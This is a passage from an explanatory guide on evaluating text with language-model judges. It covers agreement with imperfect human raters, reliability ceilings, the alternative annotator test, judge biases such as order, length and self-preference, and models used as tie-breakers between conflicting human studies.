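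Models from 2026 can agree closely with human raters on narrow questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three categories. It agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88, and ranked the four tested models in the same order as they did. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether chatbot responses broke a particular rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the model and the people, and 0.76 among the people themselves. That gap is small, but the 0.76 comes from only 90 comparisons.

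### Checking a judge against imperfect raters

Researchers test an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings, often the same kind they hoped to replace because people are unreliable. Random mistakes by the raters make a good judge look worse. Suppose the newspaper's raters mislabel 10% of summaries at random as faithful or unfaithful. A perfect judge would agree with them 90% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with them 82% of the time. The gap between the two judges shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the newspaper needs more summaries to tell which is better. Mistakes that the judge shares with the raters make it look better than it is.

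The same thing happens with correlations. Each summary's average rating is its true quality plus whatever error remains after averaging over *k* raters. A perfect judge would score only the true quality, so its correlation with the average rating can't exceed

ceiling = √(*V*(quality) / (*V*(quality) + *V*(rater)/*k*))

*V*(quality) is the variance in true quality across summaries, and *V*(rater) is the variance of raters' errors. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives this formula. The fraction under the square root is the reliability of the average rating, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the same value.

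Narayanan estimates that a single expert rating of relevance in SummEval has a reliability of 0.453. For three raters, the reliability is 3 × 0.453 / (1 + 2 × 0.453) = 0.713, and its square root is about 0.84. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of raters and adds an imperfect judge whose scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality.

| Raters per summary | Reliability | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge |
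|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

With one rater per summary, even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.67 with the ratings, which readers might easily mistake for a mediocre result. Cumlin (2026) points out in *Rho-Perfect* that the square of the ceiling estimates how well the ratings would correlate with those from a repeat of the same study. With three experts, that is about 0.71, so a perfect judge would match the experts' scores better than three new, equally good experts would.

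Narayanan's largest judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, correlated at 0.594 with the experts on relevance. Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation of 0.70 with the experts' scores if those scores had no random error. The true figure may be a little higher, because the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones. If they picked up errors from each other, they would look more reliable than they were, and the real ceiling would be lower than 0.84.

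This correction can't help if the raters measured the wrong thing. The crowd workers' average ratings in the same collection were also reliable, with a ceiling of about 0.91, but the judge's correlation with them was 0.07. From the smallest to the largest version of Qwen2.5, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

Many researchers don't compare their language-model judges with people. According to Mei and colleagues, the share of papers in which people and a model judged the same quality had fallen back to 12% by EMNLP 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain because a language model classified most of these papers, and on this question it was right for only 76% of a test sample.

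### When a judge seems to beat people

Some studies report that a language model used as a judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* shows how this can happen even if the judge is worse than a typical rater. Six people rated how well 400 messages from programmers explained the reasons for their code changes. GPT-4's agreement with the median of the six ratings was 0.75 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the people's agreement with each other was 0.69.

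That comparison favours GPT-4, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. The researchers therefore compared each person with the median of the other five, which gave 0.78. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns of the same problem in its own results, where models agreed better with the majority of annotators than pairs of annotators did with each other.

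A judge can also seem to beat people on the texts that people disagree about most, because those texts were selected for low human agreement. To measure this effect, the researchers removed one person from the panel for a set of code summaries, treated that person as the judge, and used the other two to find disputed summaries. The person appeared to beat the panel by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. A lead of this size is therefore not evidence that a model judges better than people.

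The study also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On the programmers' explanations, these models scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below the human figure of 0.78 and below the older GPT-4. They fell short of the human baseline in nearly all the overall comparisons. The researchers reused prompts that earlier studies found worked best with older models, which may have put the new ones at a disadvantage. All the texts came from software development, so the newspaper can't assume the result applies to news summaries.

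### The alternative annotator test

A correlation of 0.6 doesn't tell the newspaper whether it may replace its raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 texts. With three editors and 100 summaries, it works like this:

1. The editors and the judge label every summary as faithful or unfaithful.
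2. The newspaper sets one editor aside. For each summary, it counts how many of the other two editors chose the same label as the judge, and how many chose the same label as the editor it set aside.
3. Suppose the judge matches the other two better on 14 summaries, the editor matches them better on 16, and they do equally well on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good on 84% of summaries and the editor on 86%.
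4. The newspaper subtracts a margin from the editor's figure, because the judge is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues used 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. Editors are experts, so 86% becomes 66%. A t-test then checks whether 84% is significantly higher than 66%. Here it is (p < 0.001), so the judge beats this editor.
5. The newspaper repeats steps 2 to 4 with each of the other editors, and makes the tests stricter to allow for the fact that three tests give three chances of a lucky win.
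6. If the judge beats at least half of the editors, it passes.

In this example, the judge beats an editor even though the editor matched the other editors slightly better. With a margin of 10 points, the same labels would give a p-value of about 0.08 and the judge would lose. The margin sets how much quality the newspaper will give up for a lower price, and the newspaper should choose it before seeing the results.

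The procedure assumes that the other raters, taken together, are a good substitute for the correct answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority's label. If the editors don't open the articles, that judge repeats their mistakes. The procedure also assumes that the texts are a random sample of those the judge will rate later, and that the raters are the kind of people the judge would replace. If the raters disagree a lot, even a good judge will probably fail, which may at least alert the newspaper to unclear instructions.

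Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten collections. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. On SummEval, no model passed until the prompt included four example ratings.

The original test also needs a record of who gave each rating, and the same few people have to rate most of the texts. Many studies instead divide the work among dozens of people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes these requirements. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, picks three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and recalculates agreement. The default limit is a 10% increase in disagreement. If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if disagreement stays below the limit in at least 95% of the samples.

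Omar and colleagues ran this test with 18 models on 20 collections of texts, images, sound and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), or in 95 (47%) if each could use its best prompt. Trying several prompts gives a model several chances to pass, which inflates the second figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing for 16 of the 20 collections. The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed the test for opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed it for the persuasiveness of texts.

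One collection of images had known correct answers, which allowed a direct check of the test. People labelled 94% of these images correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when raters are mostly right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with the raters. They also recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass if people agree on almost nothing.

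A judge can also pass overall but fail for some of the people it is supposed to represent. On a collection of safety judgments, four models passed with at least one prompt when the test pooled all the raters. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only the small model Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

### The same answer every time

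People often give different scores when they rate the same summary twice, while a language model can give the same score almost every time. This makes models attractive for studies that others will want to repeat. But consistency alone doesn't make the scores useful, because a model that gave every summary a 4 would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small models that run on an ordinary computer. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

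| | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error in the judge's favourable direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points too high |

Rater noise can't explain these low correlations, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly (average correlation of 0.967 between pairs). That is far more agreement than most studies find, and the answers came from a very weak model, so many may have been obviously bad. Larger judge models would probably do better, but they could make their own mistakes just as consistently.

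A preference for whichever text comes first is a simple example. Suppose the newspaper's summarisers A and B are equally good. On 80 of 100 articles, the judge decides by quality and picks each summariser 40 times. On the other 20, it detects no difference and picks the first summary. If A always comes first, A wins 60–40, and running the judge again gives the same result. The newspaper would notice the problem only if it swapped the order and saw B win 60–40. It could run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.

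A preference for length is harder to remove, since a longer summary may be better. Narayanan's judge gave higher scores to longer summaries, but length explained little of the difference between the systems' scores. Differences between systems accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the judge's scores before adjusting for length and 36.9% after.

Judges may also favour text by models like themselves. Bavaresco and colleagues found that all their models agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, and suggest that this bias is the reason. The evidence is indirect, because the two kinds of text came from different collections with different questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own answers and those of three other models. It rated its own answers complete 2.0 percentage points more often than the human annotators did, and the other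 models' answers 0.9 to 1.5 points more often. The difference is consistent with a bias towards its own answers, but it is small enough to be chance and didn't affect the ranking.

Sometimes a judge is too strict. This is harmless if it is equally strict with every system, but *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that two judges rated fluency lower than people did, and that the difference depended on the language. A newspaper that used such a judge to compare its German and English summaries could wrongly conclude that its summariser writes less fluently in one language, when the judge is only stricter in that language.

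### Models as a tie-breaker between human studies

For ReproNLP 2025, Belz and colleagues used language models to check three evaluations where human studies had conflicted. They had some reason to think this might help, because Huidrom and Belz had examined five earlier conflicts of this kind and found that various models tended to agree strongly with one repetition and disagree with the other.

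The organisers used as many different models as the original study had raters per text. They gave the models almost the same instructions as the raters had received, told them exactly how to format an answer, and combined the answers as the original researchers had done. If they couldn't extract an answer, they used a random one.

In the study of scientific definitions by August and colleagues, the models' results agreed with the original ones. The figures are percentages of definitions in which both raters, or both models, found an error.

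| System | Original | Repetition | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 57 | 25 |
| Second | 33 | 51 | 35 |
| Third | 67 | 54 | 85 |

The models' scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores and −0.16 with those from the repetition.

The models ranked the two summarisers that Gu and colleagues compared so closely that the result can fairly be described as a tie. The average rank was 1.33 for MemSum and 1.35 for NeuSum. MemSum came first, as it had with the original raters and in one of the two repetitions, but the gap was even smaller than the 0.03 by which the other repetition had favoured NeuSum.

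For Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences, the models' ratings did not clearly favor either the original study or its repetition. The models put 10 of 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the original study and 9 in the same order as the repetition, but their scores were closer to the repetition's. They gave the system that came first in one study and last in the other a score about halfway between its scores in the two studies.

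The models' agreement with the original ranking can reasonably count as evidence. August and colleagues' original study and its repetition each used two raters, so one unusual rater could have changed either result. The models had no part in either study. If the original ranking were a fluke, models ranking at random would have matched it one time in six, since three systems can be ranked in six orders. The models' scores were also much closer to the original scores than the repetition's were.

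However, models can reproduce a result because they make the same mistakes as the people who produced it. If clumsy wording made the original raters suspect factual errors, it may have had the same effect on the models. The original papers were also public, so the models may have been trained on them. The models' judgments may also not be independent of each other. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes, even though they always agree. Belz and colleagues assume that a result is more likely to be true if the models agree strongly with it and with each other, but they add that the laboratory that got a different result may have done nothing wrong and merely recruited unusual raters.

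The models' ratings are most useful for deciding where to spend money on more human judgments. Whether a scientific definition contains an error is a factual question, so specialists could check a sample of August and colleagues' definitions and show which study was closer to the truth. Experts can't look up which of Gu and colleagues' summaries is better overall, so settling that would take a larger group of readers. With a difference this small, they might well find a tie too.
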